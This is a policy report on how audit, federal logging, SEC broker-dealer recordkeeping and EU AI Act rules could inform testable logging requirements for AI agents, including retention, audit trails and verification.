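Auditors sometimes test a control that works but doesn't address the relevant risk. In one of the PCAOB's 2024 examples, a company's main control over sales orders and prices was deficient. The auditor had to decide whether other controls made up for it, and didn't notice that they covered only some of the same risks of inaccurate or unauthorized orders and prices. In the mobile devices case, KPMG had identified a risk of fraud in the devices but tested no control against the misuse or loss of the devices themselves.

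Drafters make the equivalent mistake when they prescribe a control without naming the failure it should prevent. Under the rule "logs shall be encrypted and backed up daily", an auditor might confirm both and give the company a good report, even though its agent can send emails through a tool that the harness doesn't record. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the log, and backups guard against its loss, but neither would record those emails. A better rule would name the failure to be prevented, for example "no tool call may take effect without a log entry", and let the company choose the control.

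### What companies disclose about their own controls

KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) counts the material weaknesses that public companies disclosed in annual filings up to June 2025. In the latest count, 238 of 3,307 companies (7%) disclosed at least one, down from 9% the year before. Among companies that disclosed a weakness, the share with weaknesses involving IT, software, security or access rose every year, from 31% in 2021 (about 43 companies) to 58% in 2025 (about 138). Those 138 were roughly 4% of all the companies in the latest count.

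Most of the companies with weaknesses in their systems had trouble managing user access. They gave people rights they shouldn't have had, were slow to deal with the accounts of departed employees, or didn't review access well enough. Some also had poor controls over program changes. Either problem would make an agent's log less reliable.

One company disclosed a weakness of this kind in the tools that brought in data from outside payment or transaction processors. As a result, it also had to treat other automated controls as ineffective, along with manual controls that used information from the affected systems.

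KPMG attributes part of the rise in this share to companies including more IT systems in their assessments, and closer scrutiny could have a similar effect, so the rise doesn't prove that companies' IT controls are getting worse. The category is also broad, and companies often report several causes at once. In 2025, 98% of those with a weakness also cited missing documentation, policies or procedures. None of these figures measures how often someone altered or lost a log.

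KPMG counted 740 companies that disclosed a material weakness between 2021 and 2025, and 269 of them (36%) did so in more than one year, including nine in all five. The true repeat rate may be higher, since companies that first reported a weakness in 2025 had no later year in the count. The 36% covers weaknesses of every kind, so it is not a repeat rate for IT faults, and a company could have had a different problem each time. Still, it suggests that a logging rule should require a company to retest a repaired control and report the result.

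### What a deficient audit says about the accounts

A Part I.A deficiency seldom leads a company to correct its accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit profession's view, notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025 resulted in a restatement. That one appears to be a PwC audit, and the PCAOB describes its restatement as "unrelated to our review."

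However, the lack of restatements is weak evidence that the accounts were right. Inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public filings but have no direct access to the company's managers or books, so they often cannot tell whether an error exists. The auditor has to do more work to find out, and sometimes finds one. After the 2024 inspections, one company audited by EY and another audited by PwC restated their accounts, and two of EY's clients disclosed additional material weaknesses in their controls.

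Readers would need to interpret findings about audits of agents' logs with the same care, since a log may be complete even if an auditor failed to test it properly.

### The dispute over the 2025 results

The fall from 20% to 8% at the Big Four was so large that some observers doubt it. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and the odds for EY's drop from 28% to 5% at 1 in 6,000. Extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. The post suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but the dates of the latest four span nine weeks, which could mean that some firms were contesting findings.

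Firms can contest these findings. According to King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), a firm has 30 days to object to a draft report, and the board may change any finding. The firm can then ask the SEC to overturn findings that are "arbitrary and capricious". King & Spalding, a law firm that represents auditors, told readers there had "never been a better time" to try. In 2026 the PCAOB announced that it had updated one inspection report because of an SEC determination. No one has shown that this happened with a Big Four report, and King & Spalding admits that its explanation is speculative.

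The odds in the post rule out luck only if the two years' audits were comparable. Inspectors did choose almost the same mix of risk-based and random audits at the Big Four in both years, and they kept looking at difficult areas. At EY, for example, they reviewed revenue in 44 audits in 2024 and found Part I.A deficiencies in nine. In 2025 they reviewed it in 42 and found deficiencies in one. But the PCAOB cautions that results may not be comparable from year to year, and the individual audits chosen in 2025 may have been easier.

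EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. On October 1, 2025, it forecast a deficiency rate below 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). The new board's first members took office only in February 2026. A rate below 10% meant at most six deficient audits out of 64. The published report has three, down from 18 the year before. If the forecast reflected what inspectors had found by then, later intervention by the new board can explain at most three of the 15 fewer deficient audits. Inspectors may, however, have already been more lenient during 2025.

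Other evidence also suggests that the improvement is real. BDO's rate fell from 60% to 34% and Grant Thornton's from 48% to 33%. In October 2026, PCAOB staff reported gains at a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). Low rates also have a precedent, since the Big Four's was 12% in 2020 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*). However, a global survey of audit regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024 (Accounting Today, *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*). This is only weak evidence against the US result, because the survey covers many countries.

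Audits at the largest firms probably did improve, but the published figures can't show by how much. Draft findings are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many the PCAOB removed. Later results may not settle the question, because the board is consulting an outside council on changes to how it inspects firms and reports results. An authority that inspects agents' logs could avoid much of this dispute by publishing how many draft findings it withdrew each year, and why.

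## The US government's logging order to federal agencies

In August 2021 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' information security, ordered federal agencies to keep logs, which it specified in great detail in memorandum M-21-31. Most agencies missed the deadlines, and federal auditors later reported how many had met the requirements. In May 2026 OMB withdrew the memorandum and issued a less prescriptive one.

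### What agencies had to log

In September 2019, foreign hackers began breaking into the network of SolarWinds, whose network management software many federal agencies used. The breach became public only in December 2020. An executive order in May 2021 called for better logging, and *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021) set the requirements. Their main aim was to let each agency's top security team see logs from the whole agency, including systems that cloud companies ran for it. National security systems were exempt.

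The memo lists almost 60 categories of logs and gives each a criticality level from 0 to 3, with 0 for the categories most useful in detecting threats. Level 0 includes changes to user accounts and activity in cloud services. Firewall events and database queries are at level 1, full copies of network traffic at level 2, and changes to a spam filter's dictionary at level 3.

Agencies had to add these levels in stages, which OMB called event logging (EL) tiers. The table's last column shows how many of 23 large civilian agencies were at each tier in August 2023, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023).

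| Tier | Logs the agency keeps | Deadline | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | Some or all level 0 logs missing | None | 17 |
| EL1, basic | Level 0 | August 2022 | 3 |
| EL2, intermediate | Levels 0 to 2 | February 2023 | 0 |
| EL3, advanced | All levels | August 2023 | 3 |

Each log entry had to contain, "if applicable", a timestamp in a fixed format, a device identifier, a session or transaction number, and the source and destination addresses. Agencies had to include the username and the command only "where appropriate", and a unique event identifier only "where possible". These three fields would matter most to someone investigating an AI agent, because they show who did what and help match entries across systems. For these fields, the rule is as hard to test as "keep appropriate logs". The timestamp rule is much better drafted because it prescribes the order of the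 digits, including milliseconds and the time zone, so an auditor can check millions of entries with a short script.

One level 0 category gives the example of email servers that record the sender, recipients, subject and attachment names of every message. An auditor could use such a record to check whether an email agent's log is complete.

Agencies also had to restrict access to their logs, back them up and use hashes to detect later changes. If logging stopped unexpectedly, an automatic alert had to reach the people responsible for monitoring it, who had to investigate promptly. Such an alert can detect a server that stops sending logs, but not one that never sent any. Agencies also had to verify that logging was active on their systems, but the memo didn't require them to start from an inventory, so both checks could miss a forgotten server.

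### Retention and access

For most categories of log, the memo required 12 months in active storage, which staff can search quickly, and 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper and slower. Agencies had to keep full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours. The memo does not specify whether the 18 months start when the agency records the event or when the 12 months end. One agency could therefore delete a log a year earlier than another, and both could claim to have complied.

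Agencies also had to give relevant logs on request to the FBI and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies defend their networks. Both could set the deadline and ask for access in near real time. An auditor can easily test this duty by comparing the date of each request with the date of delivery.

### What the count showed

By the final deadline, only the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration had reached EL3. The 17 agencies at EL0 included the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

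GAO could report such a clear failure because OMB had named the logs and the dates. The same agencies scored much better on a vaguer scale. Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, rate incident response from 1 to 5 using general descriptions such as "consistently implemented". For fiscal year 2022, they rated all 23 agencies at 3 or higher and gave the Justice Department a 5. In August 2023, the Justice Department was at EL0. The two scales measure different things, since incident response also depends on plans and staff, but the ratings did not show that most agencies lacked basic logs.

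The tiers had a serious fault, however, because an agency reached a tier only if all its components met every requirement. One official told GAO that his agency had completed 98% of the EL1 requirements but was still at EL0, the same tier as an agency that had done nothing. The count of agencies that had failed therefore did not show how far short each one fell.

Counting systems is more informative. OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) examined 55 systems at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. All of them should have been at EL1 or above, and 19 were not. OPM can see how much work remains, and next year's auditors can check whether the number has fallen. A logging rule for AI agents could similarly require a result for each agent and each tool, with separate figures for tools that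 send payments or emails. That would keep a gap in an unimportant log from hiding good records elsewhere, or good records in an unimportant log from hiding gaps elsewhere.

### Why agencies fell short

Officials at 17 of the agencies cited a lack of funding or other resources, and 17 agencies needed more storage. Twelve had trouble with old systems or gaps in their technology, and eight were short of staff. One agency was collecting just over 7 terabytes of logs a day and expected to need 70, which would increase a year of logs from about 2,600 terabytes to about 25,600. Another agency estimated that it would need more than nine years unless it received enough money for contractors.

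These are the agencies' own explanations, and an agency that has missed a deadline has an incentive to blame its budget. But the reasons given by the agencies that succeeded are consistent with these explanations. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work begun before the memo, while the National Science Foundation credited close coordination with its log software supplier. Two years was probably too short for an agency starting from scratch, especially because it first had to secure the money.

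### Whether the order demanded too much data

OMB has since replaced the order with M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. In it, Vought (2026) credits the old order with improving agencies' capabilities but writes that some of its requirements, such as keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility", were impractical and too expensive for most agencies. Agencies also needed new tools to make sense of all the data, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

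The old order's design supports this criticism. A log's criticality determined when an agency had to start collecting it, but not how long the agency had to keep it. Agencies therefore had to keep records of changes to a spam dictionary for as long as records of what administrators did with their accounts. The ranking also gave agencies limited help in setting priorities, because more than a third of the categories were at level 0. In its reply to GAO, the Department of Health and Human Services asked for guidance on which logs CISA considered critical, although the memo was meant to settle that. In December 2022, about four months after the EL1 deadline, CISA had released guidance that could help agencies set priorities.

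Still, neither memo cites figures on how often investigators used each kind of log, so it isn't clear how much of the data was useless. Old logs may also be the important ones. The hackers had been in SolarWinds' own network for about 15 months when the breach became public. The new order requires agencies to keep logs for only 12 months, so after a similar breach the records of the first three months could be gone. A better rule would set the retention period for each kind of log by how long the events it records are likely to go unnoticed.

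### Whether anyone verified the tiers

Agencies had to assess their own maturity within 60 days of the 2021 memo. For its count, GAO analyzed information from OMB, reviewed documents such as the agencies' gap analyses and plans, and interviewed officials. GAO doesn't mention testing any logs in its description of its methods. The 17 results at EL0 are probably reliable anyway, because an agency has little reason to understate its own compliance, but the three at EL3 needed closer checking.

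Later evidence about one of those three, the Small Business Administration, is mixed. FedScoop reports that a review for fiscal year 2025 gave the agency the top rating for incident response, but only 2 out of 5 for managing system configurations and for managing user access, meaning it had policies but did not follow them consistently. Both are IT general controls, so the low ratings cast doubt on its logs.

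GAO recommended that 19 agencies meet the logging requirements in full, and it then asked for evidence that they had. Some agencies gave target dates. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, expected to finish by August 2024 and the Department of Labor by the end of September 2024. In May 2026, almost three years after the order's deadline, GAO still listed all 19 recommendations as open because no agency had provided sufficient evidence to close them. Some agencies may have met the requirements by then without having proved it to GAO.

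OPM's inspector general went further and validated the agency's assessment of itself. But the inspector general's auditors relied on data from OPM's own systems and disclosed that, for lack of time, they had not verified that the data were reliable. PCAOB inspectors regularly criticize company auditors for much the same omission. The inspector general's auditors also found that OPM was not feeding logs into the software its investigators would use to search them.

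### The replacement of 2026

M-26-14 lists 11 activities that an agency's logs must support, rather than categories of logs. These include determining who performed an operation, which files someone changed or destroyed, and how much data an incident affected. Each agency then writes a plan specifying its own logs. GovCIO Media & Research's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security* quotes Hemant Baidwan, a former acting security chief at the Department of Homeland Security who now works at a technology company, calling the memo a "practical reset".

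Starting from investigators' questions is a good idea that drafters of a rule for AI agents could copy. But OMB will measure each agency's coverage against the agency's own plan, so an agency could make compliance easier by writing a short one. Agencies must submit their plans to OMB and CISA, but the order doesn't require either to approve them. An auditor will at least have a definite text to test against, provided the agency wrote it before the period she examines.

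The new order also replaces the all-or-nothing tiers with percentages and starts from an inventory of each system's assets (its devices and programs). The last column of this table is the product of the two requirements, which is the smallest share of all assets that could have usable logs at each level.

| Level | Assets in the inventory | Inventoried assets with usable logs | Smallest share of all assets |
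|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 90% |

Agencies have to reach Level 3. A system can meet both of these requirements even if almost a fifth of its assets have no usable logs, and the percentages don't show whether those assets include the most sensitive ones. The inventory figure is also hard to verify, because an agency can't know that it has listed 90% of its assets unless it knows how many it has in total. An auditor would need an independent count, perhaps from a scan of the network.

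Two other parts of the memo would trouble an auditor. Agencies must report the percentage of their systems at each level, but the deadlines require an agency to achieve Level 3 without specifying for what percentage of systems, so an agency with 98% of its systems at Level 3 can't be sure whether it has complied. The retention periods also conflict. The memo's minimum requirements include keeping logs searchable for six months, but Level 3 requires only three, so an agency that kept its logs searchable for four months would meet Level 3 and breach the minimum. Stating the period once and referring to it everywhere else would have avoided this conflict.

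OMB rescinded the old order on the day it issued the new one, but the new deadlines would start only when CISA published a technical guide, the Logging Reference Architecture. An analyst quoted by CyberScoop questioned how much harm that might do. CISA published the guide on August 20, 2026, according to Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, so agencies had no required tier or level for almost seven months. Their plans are now due by November 18, and they must reach Level 1 by December 18 and Level 3 by July 6, 2027. GAO will now follow up on its 19 open recommendations using the new requirements, which makes it harder to tell whether an agency improved or the standard became easier.

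In its guide, CISA asks agencies whether they could use their logs to detect an attack and reconstruct it afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. The guide includes self-assessment tools. M-26-14 does not require an outsider to check the agencies' answers, although inspectors general can examine logging in their required annual security reviews. An inspector could test an agency's answer directly by staging a harmless intrusion and, some months later, asking staff to reconstruct it from the logs.

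## The US securities rule on electronic records

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires US broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account, to keep records such as business communications and daily lists of trades. In 1997 the SEC set conditions for keeping these records electronically, and it revised those conditions in 2022. The conditions deal with the problem, common to all logs, of how an examiner can know whether someone has changed a record since the firm stored it.

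### From unalterable storage to an audit trail

The SEC (1997) allowed broker-dealers to keep records on optical disks, such as CD-ROMs, in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase. The industry calls this format "write once, read many", or WORM. For example, a trader can't later change the recorded price of a trade.

The SEC meant the rule to be technology-neutral but wrote it with optical disks in mind, as it acknowledged in *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). A firm had to give 90 days' notice before using any other kind of electronic storage. In 2003 the SEC had to explain that a combination of hardware and software could also satisfy the rule, and in 2019 it added that software alone could.

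WORM also led many firms to keep their records twice. Their working systems changed with every trade, so they copied records to separate WORM storage used only for compliance. Examiners usually asked for records from the working systems, which were easier to search, and checked the WORM copies only if they suspected an alteration. An alteration that nobody suspected could therefore go undetected, even though the firm still held the original.

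Since 2023, firms have been able to choose between WORM and a system with an audit trail, a history of changes from which the firm can recreate the original record. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees broker-dealers, compares the old and new requirements in *Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022). The audit trail must include every change and deletion, the date and time of each action, and, "if applicable", the identity of the individual responsible. If an employee changes the price in a trade record from $41 to $14, the firm must be able to show the original price and when the employee changed it. The firm can keep the records and audit trail in the system it uses for its daily business.

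### A result that an examiner can test

In 2017 several trade associations asked the SEC for a looser rule, like one that the regulator of US futures markets had just adopted. It would have required "appropriate systems and controls" to ensure that records were authentic and reliable. The SEC refused because firms already needed appropriate systems to produce their records on request, so the new wording might add nothing. The SEC preferred the audit trail because that requirement sets "a specific and testable outcome".

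| Wording | What the firm must achieve | How an examiner could test it |
|---|---|---|
| WORM | Nobody can overwrite or erase a record during its retention period | Try to overwrite and delete a test record |
| Audit trail | The firm can produce the original of any changed or deleted record | Change and delete a test record, then ask for the original |
| "Appropriate systems and controls" | Records are authentic and reliable | Read the firm's procedures and form an opinion |

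Examiners can test compliance with the WORM requirement too, and the SEC did not claim otherwise. But its wording is weaker because it restricts firms to one kind of storage, while the audit-trail wording states what a firm must be able to produce and lets the firm choose the method. The Financial Services Institute, a trade association, objected that the audit-trail requirement also mandates a particular technology. This is partly true because firms need software that keeps a history of changes, but many products do this. One vendor told the SEC that vendors typically kept such histories already.

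Unlike WORM, the audit trail is vulnerable to a database administrator who edits both a record and its history. The test in the table shows only that the system preserves the original when someone changes a record in the ordinary way. An auditor would therefore have to test who has access to edit both, unless the firm uses cryptographic protection that exposes such edits.

The SEC's draft rule would have required the audit trail always to identify the individual who changed a record. After a commenter pointed out that automated processes often make these changes, the SEC revised the rule to cover automated changes and to require an identity only for individuals. If one of a firm's five AI agents alters a customer's record, the trail must show the alteration and its time, but the rule doesn't expressly require the firm to record which agent made it. A rule for AI agents should require the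 trail to identify the agent.

The SEC also dropped a requirement that firms be able to recreate "interim iterations" of a record. The audit trail applies only to the final records that other provisions require, such as the complete list of a day's trades, so firms don't have to keep every version of that list as trades come in. This is sensible for a running list, but an investigator looking into an agent's actions may need the intermediate versions, such as an email draft that a policy check blocked before the agent rewrote it.

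Regulators must also be able to get the records. Someone who can retrieve them, either a designated executive or an outside party, must promise in writing to provide them. The executive can name up to two employees as substitutes. On request, the firm must supply a record and its audit trail in a format that common software can read. These requirements are better than a general duty to cooperate because an examiner knows whom to ask and can check during the examination whether that person can provide the records.

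### Messages that never reached the archive

The 2022 rule requires a recordkeeping system to verify automatically that it stores records completely and accurately, but the system can only verify records that reach it. From December 2021, the SEC brought a long series of cases over business messages that employees had sent by text or on unapproved apps, outside the channels their firms archived. The industry calls these messages "off-channel".

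The SEC brought 95 such actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties from fiscal year 2022 onward, according to its April 2026 release, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The average penalty was about $24 million per action. The number of firms is higher, probably because one action can cover several related companies. BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* quotes an earlier SEC count of more than 100 firms, over 70 of them in fiscal year 2024. Another 12 firms settled in January 2025. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* correctly suggested that these settlements might be the last in the series under the outgoing administration. The totals include investment advisers, who keep records under a separate SEC rule.

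In the August 2024 orders, 26 firms admitted the facts, agreed not to break the recordkeeping rules again, and had to hire independent consultants to review their policies and procedures, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. Together they paid $392.75 million. Three firms that had reported themselves paid $5.5 million, $4.5 million and $1.6 million, while the other 23 paid an average of about $16.6 million. Self-reporting may not explain the whole gap, because the firms may also have differed in size and in how many messages they failed to keep.

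A firm with a sensible policy can still fail to archive messages. One firm allowed texting only on phones it had approved, so that it could archive the messages. IQ-EQ's *SEC’s Off-Channel Communication Enforcement Continues* reports that the phone company mistakenly enabled texting on about 1,700 other phones, and the firm failed to archive about 330,000 messages. The firm had never tested whether its approval and archiving procedures worked. It could have found the fault by comparing the phone company's list of text-enabled phones with its own list of approved phones, without reading any messages.

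This firm's archive could have passed every test in the table above, because each message in it might have been exactly as the employee sent it, with a perfect history. Similarly, making an agent's log harder to alter would not add the tool calls that the harness never recorded.

AI also gives employees a new way to work off-channel. An employee might paste a client's question into a personal chatbot account and send back the answer, leaving the firm with no record of how the answer was produced. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) advises firms to consider providing approved AI tools to reduce "off-channel GenAI usage". A firm can't monitor every phone and account its employees own, but it decides which tools and passwords its agents receive. It is therefore fair to demand more complete records of agents than of employees.

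The SEC's current leadership has rejected the messaging cases. In a 2026 release, the SEC described them as a misinterpretation of the law and a misuse of resources, and noted that they "identified no direct investor harm". That last point is weaker than it sounds, because the messages that firms failed to keep might have contained evidence of harm. But it is reasonable to ask whether $2.3 billion was proportionate when the SEC had alleged only missing records.

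### AI outputs and agent actions

FINRA says in *GenAI*, a section of the annual oversight report it published in December 2025, that its existing rules apply to AI as they would to any other technology. A firm may therefore have to keep an AI system's output as a record, depending on what the output contains and who receives it. Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, each with its own review and retention duties.

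FINRA is much less definite about recording how the system arrived at its output. It suggests that firms monitor prompts and responses, which "may include" storing logs of both and tracking which model version they used and when. For agents, it says firms may wish to consider "how to track agent actions and decisions." It warns that multi-step tasks can be difficult to trace or explain, but it doesn't specify which steps a firm should log.

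FINRA executive Ruppert reports in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* on FINRA's conversations with numerous firms that are starting to explore AI agents, including some that monitor trading for manipulation and others that execute trades. Ruppert says the post creates no new requirements.

A broker-dealer's agent might read a customer's file, draft an email recommending a bond, revise it, send it, and buy the bond when the customer agrees. The table shows how the rules would probably apply.

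| Record | Must the firm keep it? |
|---|---|
| The purchase | Yes, in the daily record of trades |
| The email to the customer | Almost certainly, as a communication about the firm's business |
| The employee's instruction to the agent | Unclear, since it may not count as a communication |
| The first draft of the email | Not under the audit-trail requirement, unless another provision requires it |
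| The agent's reading of the file and other tool calls | Unclear, though FINRA suggests considering how to track them |

If the customer later complains that the bond was unsuitable, the first two records will show what the agent recommended and bought. An investigator would need the tool calls to find out whether the agent had read that the customer was retired and needed the money within a year. The firm's duty to keep records is clearer for the results of the agent's work than for the steps that explain them.

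### What remains undecided

Broker-dealers must keep communications relating to their "business as such", and much of the uncertainty comes from that phrase, which has been in the rule since 1961 without a definition, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. In 2001 the SEC explained that whether a firm must keep a message depends on the message's content and audience. This helps with an email to a customer, but the audience is hard to identify when an employee instructs an agent, or when one agent passes a task to another.

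The SEC's agenda for October 2026 included a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase, as ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July. A second proposal concerned investment advisers' records. Because the SEC labelled both "deregulatory", Sidley expects them to narrow which records firms must keep. A narrower rule could still be easier to test if it stated plainly which agent records it covers.

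FINRA is also reconsidering its requirement that a qualified supervisor approve most communications to retail customers before the firm uses them. FINRA considers this difficult with large volumes of AI-generated content, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based*. Under the proposal in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), which was open for comment until September, firms would decide for themselves which communications need approval in advance. If firms check fewer messages beforehand, investigators will depend more on the records. Arroyave, in *Comment on Regulatory Notice 26-14*, supports the change but argues that supervision starts with recording messages, because nobody can review a message that the firm didn't record.

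The industry's main objection to broad recordkeeping is that it costs too much for what it achieves. In October 2025, SIFMA, the trade association for large securities firms, asked the SEC to limit the duty to messages with clients that concern investment advice or transactions in substance, and to exclude trivial material such as emojis. Its proposal, *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today’s Communications Practices* (SIFMA, 2025), also asks for a uniform retention period of three years, instead of three for broker-dealers and five for advisers. SIFMA argues that the rule can even make records less secure, because some cloud companies refuse to sign the written promises required of those who store records, which deters firms from using modern systems.

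For agents, keeping everything would create further risks. A full log of the bond agent's work would copy the customer's age, income and account details out of the firm's protected systems and expose them to anyone who could read the log. With WORM storage, the firm couldn't erase those details until the retention period ended. These are good reasons to record which version of which file the agent read, without copying its contents. But that works only if the firm also keeps that version.

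SIFMA's proposal to limit the duty to messages with clients would work badly for agents, because it would leave out most of what an agent does before it contacts anyone. The safe harbor requested in SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* makes more sense, since no firm can stop every employee from texting a client on a private phone. Firms with reasonable policies and procedures would no longer face what SIFMA regards as strict liability, meaning liability for a missing message even if the firm was careful. However, "reasonable" is as hard to test as "appropriate". The firm with the 1,700 phones could have argued that its policy was reasonable even though it had never tested the policy. The SEC could avoid that argument by offering the safe harbor only to firms that regularly compare their archive with an outside list, such as the phone company's, and correct the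 gaps they find.

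## The EU AI Act's logging articles

The SEC's rule applies to records that broker-dealers must already keep. The EU AI Act's requirements start earlier, with the design of the AI system, and mostly don't specify what the log must contain. The Act's logging articles cover only high-risk AI systems, either for a listed use such as recruitment or in a regulated product such as a medical device. They place duties on the provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority.

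These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act and took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. One reason for the delay was a shortage of harmonized standards, European technical standards that give providers who follow them a presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

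Some agents may be exempt for longer. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The auditor of an agent sold in November 2027 would therefore need a dated list of later changes to its model, prompt and tools to tell whether the articles apply.

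### The duties and how to test them

The table is based on Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The amendment did not change the wording on what to log or how long to keep the logs.

| Duty | Who | Evidence | Clear breach | Testable as written? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging, Art. 12(1) | Provider | A test run and its log | The system cannot write a log | Yes, but only that some log exists |
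| Enable logging of events relevant to three purposes, Art. 12(2) | Provider | Technical documentation and test runs | The log serves one of the purposes not at all | Barely; it needs a standard |
| Log four items for remote biometric identification, Art. 12(3) | Provider | A test search | One of the items is missing | Yes |
| Explain how to collect, store and interpret logs, "where relevant", Art. 13(3)(f) | Provider | Instructions for use | The deployer must collect logs and the instructions don't explain how | Mostly |
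| Keep logs for at least six months, Arts. 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer | Oldest entries and deletion settings | Deletion after four months that no other law calls for | Yes for the six months, no for "control" |
| Monitor the system in use, Arts. 72 and 26(5) | Provider and deployer | Monitoring plan and records of reviews | The provider has no plan | Its existence, yes; its quality needs guidance |
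| Give authorities access to logs, Art. 21(2) | Provider | The request and the reply | Refusal of a reasoned request | Yes for a refusal, no for a delay |
| Report serious incidents, Art. 73 | Provider | Dates of discovery and report | A report after the deadline | Yes, if the date of discovery is clear |

### What the system must be able to record

Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The provider only has to build in this capability, and can comply even if the deployer then switches logging off. The deployer must keep the logs that the system generates, but with logging off there are none. Another article partly closes this gap by requiring deployers to follow the instructions for use. An auditor can therefore report a breach if the instructions require the deployer to leave logging on, but probably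 can't if they don't mention it.

The second paragraph, which the European Commission's *Article 12* page reproduces, lists the three purposes. The system must be able to log events relevant for:

- identifying situations in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification"
- helping the provider monitor it after sale
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

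A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Giving an agent a new model or a new tool could be one, which is a good reason to log the model version and the tool list. But a provider could reply that it keeps this information in its release notes, and the article does not settle whether that is enough. It requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", so two competent auditors could arrive at different lists of fields. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) turn the Act's requirements into a list of checks. They find that few such lists exist and accept that others could reasonably divide the requirements differently.

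The provider's technical documentation may help an auditor more than Article 12 itself. A provider that has not applied harmonized standards must describe in detail how it meets each requirement for high-risk systems, including logging. If the provider commits to logging every tool call with its inputs, an auditor can run the agent and compare the log with that commitment. The weakness is that the provider writes the description it is tested against, so a provider that promises little can pass easily. The US government's new logging order has the same weakness, because each agency writes the plan that OMB will measure it against.

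The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as one that compares faces in a station's camera footage with a police database. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. An auditor can test this in an afternoon by staging a search with a known face. But the Act requires the input only when there is a match, so a log that meets only this minimum won't help her estimate how many people the system failed to recognize.

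### What Article 12 does not require

In Article 12, "over the lifetime of the system" describes how long the system must be able to write logs, not how long anyone must keep them. Articles 19 and 26(6) set the retention periods.

The Act also does not expressly require tamper-evident logs, meaning logs built so that a later change can be detected. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* correctly notes that the word "tamper-proof" does not appear in Article 12. Its author, who is building a product that signs log entries, argues that any scheme with a separately held key and a chain of signatures will satisfy the intent of Article 12. That claim is too strong, because signatures don't show that a log contains the events that matter for the three purposes.

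Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs among their checks, but they place the check under human oversight and take it from an audit manual by ISACA, an association of IT auditors. The nearest wording in the Act is in the article on cybersecurity, under which a system must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who try to change its outputs, its performance or the way people use it. That may not cover an engineer who edits the company's own log, because the engineer may not count as a third party and the log may not count as an output.

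A better argument for an implied requirement rests on Article 8, which ties compliance to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A log that anyone with a password can rewrite undetected arguably falls short of that. But an auditor who reported a breach on that ground would be interpreting the law, not just testing compliance with it, so a standard would have to settle the question first.

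### Six months, or longer if appropriate

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that is "appropriate to the intended purpose" and at least six months long. Financial institutions keep theirs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. An auditor can easily test the six-month minimum by looking for entries from six months ago, checking the deletion settings and asking whether anyone has changed them.

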